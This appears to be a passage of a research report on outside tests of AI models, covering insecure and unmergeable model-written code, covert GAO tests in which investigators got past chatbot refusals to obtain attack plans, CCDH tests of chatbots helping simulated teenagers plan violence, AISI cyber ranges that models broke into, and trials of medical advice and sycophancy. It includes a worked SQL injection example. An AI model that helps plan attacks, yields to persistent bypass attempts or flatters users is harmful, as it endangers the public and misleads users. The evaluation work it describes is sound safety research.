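Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* that mistakes in the triage advice of OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians, leaned towards too much urgency. Products built on language models can evidently fail in opposite directions, so the ChatGPT Health figure shouldn't be generalised to all language models. A single test soon after launch also can't show whether the problem shrinks as the underlying model improves.

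### Code that works but is insecure

Faulty code comes in three kinds that need different tests. Some code fails to do what the user asked. Some does it but has a security flaw that an attacker could exploit. Some passes every test but is so badly written, or so disruptive to the rest of the program, that the project's maintainers would reject it.

The second kind is the hardest for a user without security training to notice. A login page that inserts whatever a visitor types into a database command has this kind of fault. For an ordinary visitor, the command might be:

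`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'anna' AND password = 'secret'`

An attacker who knows only Anna's name enters `anna' --` as the name and leaves the password empty, and the command becomes:

`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'anna' --' AND password = ''`

The attacker's quotation mark closes the name early. Many databases treat the rest of a line after two hyphens as a comment, so the database ignores the password check and returns Anna's record. This attack is called *SQL injection* because the command is written in SQL. The standard remedy is to send the database a command with blanks and send the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as part of the command.

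*BaxBench* (2025) tests model-written backends, the parts of an application that run on a server, for errors and security flaws. It combines 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. Even the flagship models among the 11 tested rarely produced code that was both correct and secure.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the security of code that agents add to existing software with little supervision. Its benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 feature requests taken from open-source projects. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code for 57% of the requests but secure code for only 11.8%. If all the secure solutions also worked, about four in five working solutions had a security flaw. Giving agents hints about the likely vulnerability did not solve the problem.

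Zhao and colleagues built SusVibes as a challenge set, choosing requests for which human programmers had written vulnerable code. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that agents write less secure code than people do, and the rate of flaws in everyday programming should be lower. The 57% and 11.8% figures can still be compared, because they describe the same tasks. Someone who judged the agent's work by whether it ran would have greatly overestimated how much of it was safe to release.

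These results cover models from 2025 or earlier. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so comparing their results doesn't show how fast models are improving. There is no strong reason to expect the security of models' code to improve as fast as its correctness, because rewarding security automatically requires someone to write attacks as well as ordinary tests.

### Code that passes its tests but gets rejected

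SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench problems that people checked to make sure the tests were fair. Solving 60% of them does not necessarily mean that an AI model could resolve 60% of such problems in practice. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four people who help maintain three of the benchmark's software projects review 296 AI-written patches, or proposed changes, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

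Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, and METR scored the models relative to that figure. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were about 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the benchmark's automatic tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the models' patches that passed the tests.

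Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. From Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers accepted hardly rose, but many patches that would once have failed the tests were now faulted only for poor style. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on style. The defects became less serious before the acceptance rate rose, so a count of accepted patches would miss that early progress.

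METR's estimate of the trend is much less certain than its estimate of the gap. Scores based on maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores on the automatic tests, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that were the best when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points and the standard error grew to 12.1. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores. One could reasonably say that code which fails outright is becoming rarer and mergeable code more common, but not that one trend is clearly faster than the other.

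The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could resolve many of the complaints about quality. However, it told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which may have favored the agents because a real project might have required them.

### Memorised answers and ageing tests

A model trained on a test's questions and answers can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Researchers call this *contamination*. The usual protection is to publish only some of the questions and compare scores on the public and private ones. Artificial Analysis published a tenth of its original questions. On the newer version, average scores across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the public and private questions.

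Wu and colleagues also cheated deliberately, giving one model the published NOHARM cases with the experts' recommendations and training another to memorise them. Both did almost perfectly on the published cases and clearly worse on the private ones. No model in the main comparison showed this pattern, which is good evidence that none had memorised the answers. However, this test wouldn't detect whether a developer had trained a model on many similar cases.

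Models are more likely to have seen the answers to code benchmarks, because solutions to tasks from open-source projects are usually public. Private tests avoid this problem. FrontierCode 2.0, which Artificial Analysis runs, has 132 unpublished tasks in real projects. It grades each change on whether a maintainer would merge it, so it also addresses the weakness that METR found.

Even on a clean, current benchmark, a model's score can differ from that of the product people use. Researchers usually send questions to a model automatically, through an interface meant for programmers. When Wu and colleagues also typed the NOHARM cases into clinical products by hand, every product they could test both ways scored lower in the manual test. The manual tests took place up to two months earlier, so updates to the products may explain some of the difference.

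## Outside tests of help with violence and cyberattacks

Outside testers have to pose as someone planning an attack to find out how a chatbot responds to such a person. They can't let a physical attack go ahead, so they judge the chatbot's answers instead. For cyberattacks, they can build a network and see whether a model manages to break into it.

### The US government's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of the US Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling the companies. It chose them because they were the four most used chatbots at the time. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), dated 16 October and released on 18 November, reports that all four gave information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack.

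After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the electrical grid to cause economic damage. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and did not disclose which chatbot gave which answers. The investigators' requests triggered safeguards, including refusals, on all four chatbots, but the investigators bypassed them with methods that GAO calls common. They needed less than 12 hours with each chatbot.

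GAO then checked the information through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged the plans largely viable. It changed some of the checks for safety and did not test every instruction. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* mentions several errors, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date that didn't match any scheduled event. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology and cybersecurity audits, said the answers in the bombing scenario were free of hallucinations. But only the chatbots in that scenario proposed exact dates, so the wrong date presumably came from one of them.

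Some of the companies' safeguards took effect too late, because an attacker could already have copied the answers. One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, though GAO couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or faults.

### What the companies disputed

AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* reports that Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it couldn't verify GAO's findings. Anthropic also objected that GAO had not compared the chatbots with ordinary internet searches. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful, but that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope.

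Anthropic's objection seems right. Without a comparison, the tests can't show marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing tools. The 12-hour figure also lacks a comparison. Cybernews writes that such planning would normally take weeks or months, but GAO did not measure how long it takes without a chatbot. GAO could have given a second team the same scenarios and only a search engine. A similar comparison by Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks, so it is unclear what one would find for bombs or the grid.

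OpenAI raised a different objection, arguing that GAO did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, other research and GAO's own analysis. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* confirms that the investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. GAO referred OpenAI to its description of its methods and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. That answers whether the safeguards failed but doesn't settle how far a novice would get, because knowing what to ask, what to discard and how to fit the pieces together is part of the skill a novice lacks.

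OpenAI also reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and gave the same prompts to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* adds that OpenAI found that three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and that Astra refused the prompts that led to them.

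If those three were among the 325, ChatGPT broke OpenAI's policy in less than 1% of its responses, yet GAO still got usable information. Those three answers may have been enough. Or much of what GAO used may have come from answers that OpenAI considers acceptable and that became dangerous only in combination. That would be harder to fix, because a stricter refusal on any single prompt wouldn't address it.

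The rerun is weak evidence that Astra would have resisted the investigators. OpenAI ran it itself, and GAO did not verify it. More importantly, OpenAI reused requests written for an older model. If Astra had refused, an investigator would have tried something else, as GAO's investigators did when the older models refused. The rerun shows that the old requests mostly stopped working, which is an improvement, but a smaller one than resisting a person who adapts.

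Google likewise said GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, said it moderates accounts differently according to risk, and that the paid American accounts GAO used are lower risk than free or foreign ones. Grok may therefore have stricter limits for other users, but an attacker in the United States can also buy a subscription.

GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had tested the chatbots at one point in time, with too few trials for statistical significance, and that nobody should use the results to rank them. The small sample matters less for GAO's main finding, because one success is enough to show that someone can get past a chatbot's safeguards, and GAO succeeded with all four. But the sample is too small to estimate how many people with the same aim would succeed, or how long they would typically need.

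### Ten chatbots and simulated teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, had already published *Killer Apps*, a comparison of chatbots made with CNN, in March 2026. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers set up accounts as 13-year-old boys and tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025 across 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues. CCDH's own summary, copied in *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, says the researchers first presented themselves as people planning violence and then asked about locations and weapons.

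Eight of the ten chatbots were regularly willing to help. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of violence. CCDH found that Character.AI encouraged attacks. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that DeepSeek ended a conversation about choosing a rifle with "Happy (and safe) shooting!"

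CCDH measured how often a chatbot assisted, refused or discouraged the user across many responses, so a product could do well while still helping occasionally. GAO instead recorded whether its investigators eventually got usable information from a chatbot, however many refusals came first, and checked whether the information was sound. A chatbot that refused 90% of harmful requests would look good by CCDH's measure. But if each request had an independent 10% chance of success, someone who made 20 requests would have an 88% chance of getting at least one answer, and the chatbot would probably fail GAO's test.

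This is why Claude could do best in CCDH's comparison and still give GAO's investigators what they wanted a few months later. CCDH's figures are more informative about a teenager who asks openly and gives up when refused, and GAO's findings about an adult who is determined to get an answer.

The differences between chatbots are probably CCDH's most useful result. All ten received the same kinds of request at about the same time, and some mostly refused, so the help that others gave was avoidable with existing technology. The exact ranking is less certain. Gizmodo's *AI chatbots are mostly helpful when planning public acts of violence* calls the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. With 18 scenarios of equal weight, a different outcome in one would move a chatbot's score by more than five percentage points. Several of the companies said they had improved their products' safety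 since the tests.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks by having them attack *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take human experts 20 hours.

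Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the steps on average. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all of them, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version did so in 6 of 10 attempts in May.

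Ten attempts per version are too few to be confident about the improvement from 3 to 6. If the two versions were equally able and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, the newer one would get six or more of the nine about 18% of the time by chance. The underlying change could also be small. If the steps were independent, raising a model's reliability on each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would raise its chance of finishing from 30% to 60%. But the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before, including the earlier version of Mythos, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Chance is therefore less likely to explain the whole improvement.

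AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the model has to gain administrative control of the research systems. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke in without human help.

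| Range | Published | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
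| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range. The fastest run took five hours, but the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts but may still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would get the same result about one time in 20. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is still far too large to be due to chance.

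The models also used methods that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A model that had only memorised known attacks would be unlikely to do this, so it is better evidence of general problem-solving ability than success on a range with a planted attack route.

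### How a defended network differs

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and AISI doesn't penalise a model for actions that would set off alarms. On a real network, those alarms may lead defenders to stop an intruder partway through the attack. AISI therefore said in April that it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems.

Zero Energy fills part of this gap. It has automated protection on its machines, stronger access controls and separate areas for corporate, management and research systems. But no security team watched the network, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off one important Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

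The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable judgement of the models' ability, since better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved their performance. But the results don't establish a minimum success rate against real companies, because the configuration mistake made the attack easier than AISI intended and an alert security team could have made it much harder.

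Real networks can also be easier targets than Zero Energy, which is small and lacks the real users, old systems and cloud services that can give an attacker more ways in. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said it may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He said the results don't prove that AI can reliably breach any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

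AISI could measure how much a security team matters by running the same models against the same network with and without a team defending it. Even a team that rarely stopped the intrusion might detect it early enough to limit the damage, and a record of only successes and failures would not show this.

### Willingness and ability

AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so those tests measure *ability*, meaning what a model can do for an attacker. CCDH mainly measured *willingness*, meaning how readily a model helps someone who appears to intend harm, and a model can be high in ability but low in willingness, or the reverse.

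Suppose one chatbot answers 90% of harmful requests, but only 1% of its answers are good enough to advance an attack. Another answers just 5%, but 60% of its answers are good enough. A harmful request then has a 0.9% chance of getting useful help from the first chatbot and a 3% chance from the second. A test that measured only how often they answer would make the second look 18 times safer, although it is more than three times as likely to help an attacker.

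A test of ability alone can overstate the risk. A model that solves Zero Energy adds little risk if attackers can't get it to help them, and AISI says its results don't describe the public versions, which have their safeguards switched on. A risk estimate that multiplied a model's compliance by its ability would still leave out how many people want to attack, how often they try, and what they could do without the model.

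GAO came closest to testing both, because its investigators had to overcome refusals and then checked what they had obtained. But Walsh told Cybernews that a chatbot can't go to the shop for its user, whereas cybersecurity agents are already "doing the thing". Ability on a cyber range is therefore closer to actual harm than the quality of a written plan, though harm still requires a target the model can reach and defenders who don't stop it.

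Developers can keep a highly capable model refusing harmful requests only while they control it. Haigh cited AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the leading ones by four to six months, and expected open models to reach abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. A test with the safeguards disabled would be a fairly good guide to what such a model can do for an attacker who runs it on private machines.

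## Experiments with people who use models in good faith

People who consult a model about their health leave out symptoms, overlook good advice and sometimes correct bad advice, so their decisions can be worse or better than the model's answer. A randomised experiment measures those decisions. Researchers randomly assign people to use a model or do without it, so the groups are otherwise alike on average, even in traits nobody measured. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the model is the likely cause.

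As with uplift, what the result means depends on what the comparison group uses. Comparing sound advice with faulty advice shows how much harm the faults do, but not whether people would have done better with no advice.

### Members of the public with a medical question

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial in which 1,298 adults in the UK imagined that they were ill. In one of the ten scenarios, a student had a sudden, severe headache on a night out. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

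One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Most people did two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%, on average. In every group of people who used one of these models, fewer than 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the right course of action. The control group chose the right course of action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. That ratio would correspond, for example, to 46% instead of 33%.

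| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The models mentioned relevant conditions less often in conversation, partly because people told them too little. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. People were also only slightly better than chance at picking the correct conditions from the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions that people finally listed.

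The models made some of the mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

These losses explain why people using a chatbot did worse than the models, but not why they named fewer relevant conditions than people without a chatbot. The chatbot may have led people to settle early on a single explanation. That would have lowered their results, since one correct condition was enough to score, but the trial didn't test whether it happened.

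Tests without human participants would not have predicted the outcome. Bean and colleagues gave the models exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it had a success rate below 20%. They also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and they mostly did badly on different scenarios. This is a reason for caution about any safety test that relies on simulated users, including OpenAI's tests on mental health.

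Nobody in the trial was ill. A person with real symptoms can describe them in more detail and has more reason to keep asking, but may be too frightened to think clearly. The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but think it unclear whether people using them would also do better. A model that questioned users as a doctor does could get more of the details they omit, but it would also have to make its best suggestion stand out.

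### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors are better placed than patients to notice a mistake in a model's advice. Researchers test how often they do by planting errors in the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial, held in Pakistan in mid-2025, that tested for automation bias, which is overreliance on a machine's advice. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. Half got the advice unaltered, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

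The physicians with unaltered advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice contained planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both got sound advice, the gap in the other three was about 37 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. The trial had no group without a model, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

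The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions led radiologists to make more mistakes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the study measures how doctors respond to advice they attribute to AI, not how well any product works.

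Records from clinics show a similar pattern at lower error rates. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, evaluators reviewed a model's advice to clinicians in African primary care and found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% of its responses. Clinicians appeared to have adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 of these 115 cases and partly in another 42, which together make up 58%. This was a review of records, not an experiment, and the evaluators had to infer what had influenced each clinician.

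The evidence from real care is mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which patients talked to a chatbot before they saw a specialist. To check whether physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments, the researchers compared notes by physicians who had its help with notes by physicians who didn't, and couldn't reliably tell them apart. This suggests that physicians weren't copying, but the notes would also look alike if physicians had made little use of the chatbot.

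Warnings may help users catch a model's errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on three other models' ratings of the advice. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw the advice alone. The warnings may have made them more careful, but they could also use the signal to identify which answers to doubt. A product could offer the same help only if the other models recognised real errors as well as they recognised planted ones.

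### Trials in which doctors benefited

Using a good model doesn't necessarily improve a person's performance, even when researchers haven't planted errors. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave physicians access to GPT-4 and compared them with physicians who had only conventional resources. The physicians with GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better, although GPT-4 did well by itself. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks, and other work suggesting that the gains are larger when physicians have been trained in AI.

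The way a model presents its advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without a model. A diagnosis alone or a ranked list of five possibilities did not significantly improve accuracy.

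GPT-4 made the mistakes in this trial itself. When it gave a list of diagnoses with a wrong one at the top, radiologists gave that same diagnosis in 63% of cases if its explanation was sound and 80% if it wasn't. When it gave only a diagnosis, or explained its reasoning step by step, they matched its wrong answer in only 25% to 31% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that an explanation may let a radiologist see where the reasoning fails. But GPT-4 got only four to seven of the 20 cases wrong, depending on the format, and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes unaided. GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it explained its steps, which accounts for part of the benefit of those explanations.

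Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a model with real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors there, to keep patient records with or without the model's comments on them. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

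Experts who reviewed a sample of the records found that officers with the model produced better diagnoses, notes and treatment plans, but their patients did not clearly do better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the model group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the range of uncertainty ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, which includes no effect.

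Ignoring good advice was a bigger problem in these clinics than following bad advice. The experts also reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and rated 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. They judged that the officer's decision to follow or ignore the alert was unjustified in 716 cases. Only 82 alerts fell short of the experts' top two ratings, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions were about advice the experts considered sound.

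### Models that agree too readily

Sycophancy can do harm even when the answer contains no false statement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common sycophancy is in personal advice and then tested its effects. The researchers gave 11 models posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. When the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

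The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the person at fault in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The researchers had set the chatbot either to endorse the user's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, or to be less agreeable. Participants in all three experiments rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

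| Experiment | Feeling in the right, agreeable reply against the other | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral style | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live conversation about a real conflict | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The live conversation is closest to ordinary use and had the smallest effects, about one point on the scale for feeling in the right and half a point for willingness to repair. Neither a neutral style nor the label "AI" reduced the influence of the agreeable replies, so telling users that the adviser is a machine probably wouldn't protect them. The agreeable replies may have worked by narrowing people's attention to their own side. In an exploratory analysis, these replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

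Participants nevertheless trusted the agreeable model more, were more willing to use it again, and rated its answers 9% higher in quality, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title. A developer who trains a model on such ratings would make it more agreeable.

The experiments compared two kinds of reply but had no group that received neither, so the difference could come from the agreeable replies hardening people's views, from the critical replies softening them, or from both. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, and someone who was right to feel wronged might be better off not apologising. The imagined quarrels avoided this problem because the forum had reached a verdict, but they involved no relationship that the participant cared about. All three experiments measured intentions straight after the conversation, not whether anyone apologised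 later.

### Programmers and security flaws

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks. Everyone could use the web, and 33 of them could also use Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Those with Codex wrote secure code less often than those without it in four of the five tasks the team analysed.

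| Task | Secure with Codex | Secure without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

In the database task, 36% of the people with Codex left the program open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it. Codex often wrote code that put the user's text straight into the database command. In the fifth task, which used C, the team found no large difference in security between the two groups.

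People with Codex were on average more confident that their code was secure, in every task. Those in that group who wrote insecure answers trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure ones did. Of the secure answers, 87% required significant edits to Codex's output.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because the comparison group had only 14 people. Its 7% in the database task is one person. After Perry and colleagues controlled for experience and corrected for the number of tests, Codex had no significant effect in any single task. Its effect across all tasks combined narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.056). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which programmers with an assistant wrote only 10% more security bugs. That experiment also used a C task, so the harm may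 depend on the language and the kind of flaw.

Codex completed short pieces of code, but current agents write whole features, so the error rates in these experiments are weak evidence about today's tools. Users may well still be overconfident in the code's security, because a program with a security hole still runs normally, and people who use agents read less of the code.

### Do rarer errors cost more?

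These experiments partly support OpenAI's warning that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful. People, including doctors with training and long experience, miss many errors. The mammogram study also shows that readers miss errors after a run of correct suggestions. But every reader saw the same run, so the study can't show whether an unreliable start would have made them more careful.

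Trust also doesn't seem to follow accuracy closely. Participants in the sycophancy experiments put more trust in the model that gave them worse advice. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classed as highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. The treatment results showed that all the patients were equally sensitive, but the physicians struggled to learn this. The system wasn't a chatbot, but if people keep trusting a system after seeing it fail, they already miss many of its errors. Making it more accurate would then mostly prevent harm, because users already check it so little that trusting it more wouldn't make them miss many more errors.

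The stronger form of OpenAI's claim, that total harm rises, can hold only up to a point, because people can't miss more than 100% of the errors. Clinicians in the African review acted at least partly on 58% of the harmful recommendations. If a better model made fewer than 58% as many harmful recommendations, total harm would fall even if clinicians acted on every one.

The claim is most plausible for experts who now check carefully and least plausible for people who already accept most of what they read. A specialist who now misses one error in ten would miss all of them if she stopped checking, so twice as many errors would get past her even if the model made only a fifth as many. None of the trials described here compared a reliable model with an unreliable one over time, which a direct test would require. They also don't show whether the errors that remain in a better model are more serious.

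### What short trials miss

Most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours. People who use a model for months may learn where it fails, or may lose the habit of checking. The planted errors were also far more common than errors in practice. Half of the cases in the two diagnostic trials contained one, while 7.8% of responses in the African review contained harmful recommendations. Frequent errors give doctors more chances to become suspicious, so the trials may understate how often doctors miss an occasional one. But a doctor with a real patient can order a test or ask a colleague, which a written case doesn't allow.

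These trials are also limited by the models they used. The newest one named is ChatGPT-5.1, and most of the results come from GPT-4, GPT-4o or Codex. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the failures in the Oxford trial came largely from how people and models interacted, which more medical knowledge wouldn't necessarily improve.

Experiments of this size can hardly detect rare, severe harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,298 participants would have about a 12% chance of including at least one such case, and the ethical rules that keep participants safe would lower that chance further. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose low-stakes conflicts. Such a study would not capture the delusions and suicides that news reports and, in some cases, lawsuits have linked to over-agreeable chatbots. Even the Kenyan trial, with almost 10,000 patients, recorded only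 six deaths, and reviewers attributed none of them to the model. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in rare events such as death or hospital admission would take more than 100,000 patients.

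## Experiments on whether models help people do harm

Rare outcomes are also a problem in trials of misuse, and researchers can't let participants carry out the harm itself, so they measure progress on a harmless task that needs much the same skills. In an uplift trial, researchers usually give one randomly chosen group a model and internet access, and the other only internet access. They state their main measure of success, called the *endpoint*, before they see any results. Otherwise they could compare the groups on 20 measures and report the one on which the model helped most.

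Many trials have been too small to show reliably whether a model helps. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists an uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, which gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. If a model doubled the chance of success on a task from 20% to 40%, a trial with ten people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about 13% of the time. About 22% of the time, the group with the model would do no better than the group without it. Finding no effect in a trial of that size is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't help.

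### Eight weeks in a laboratory

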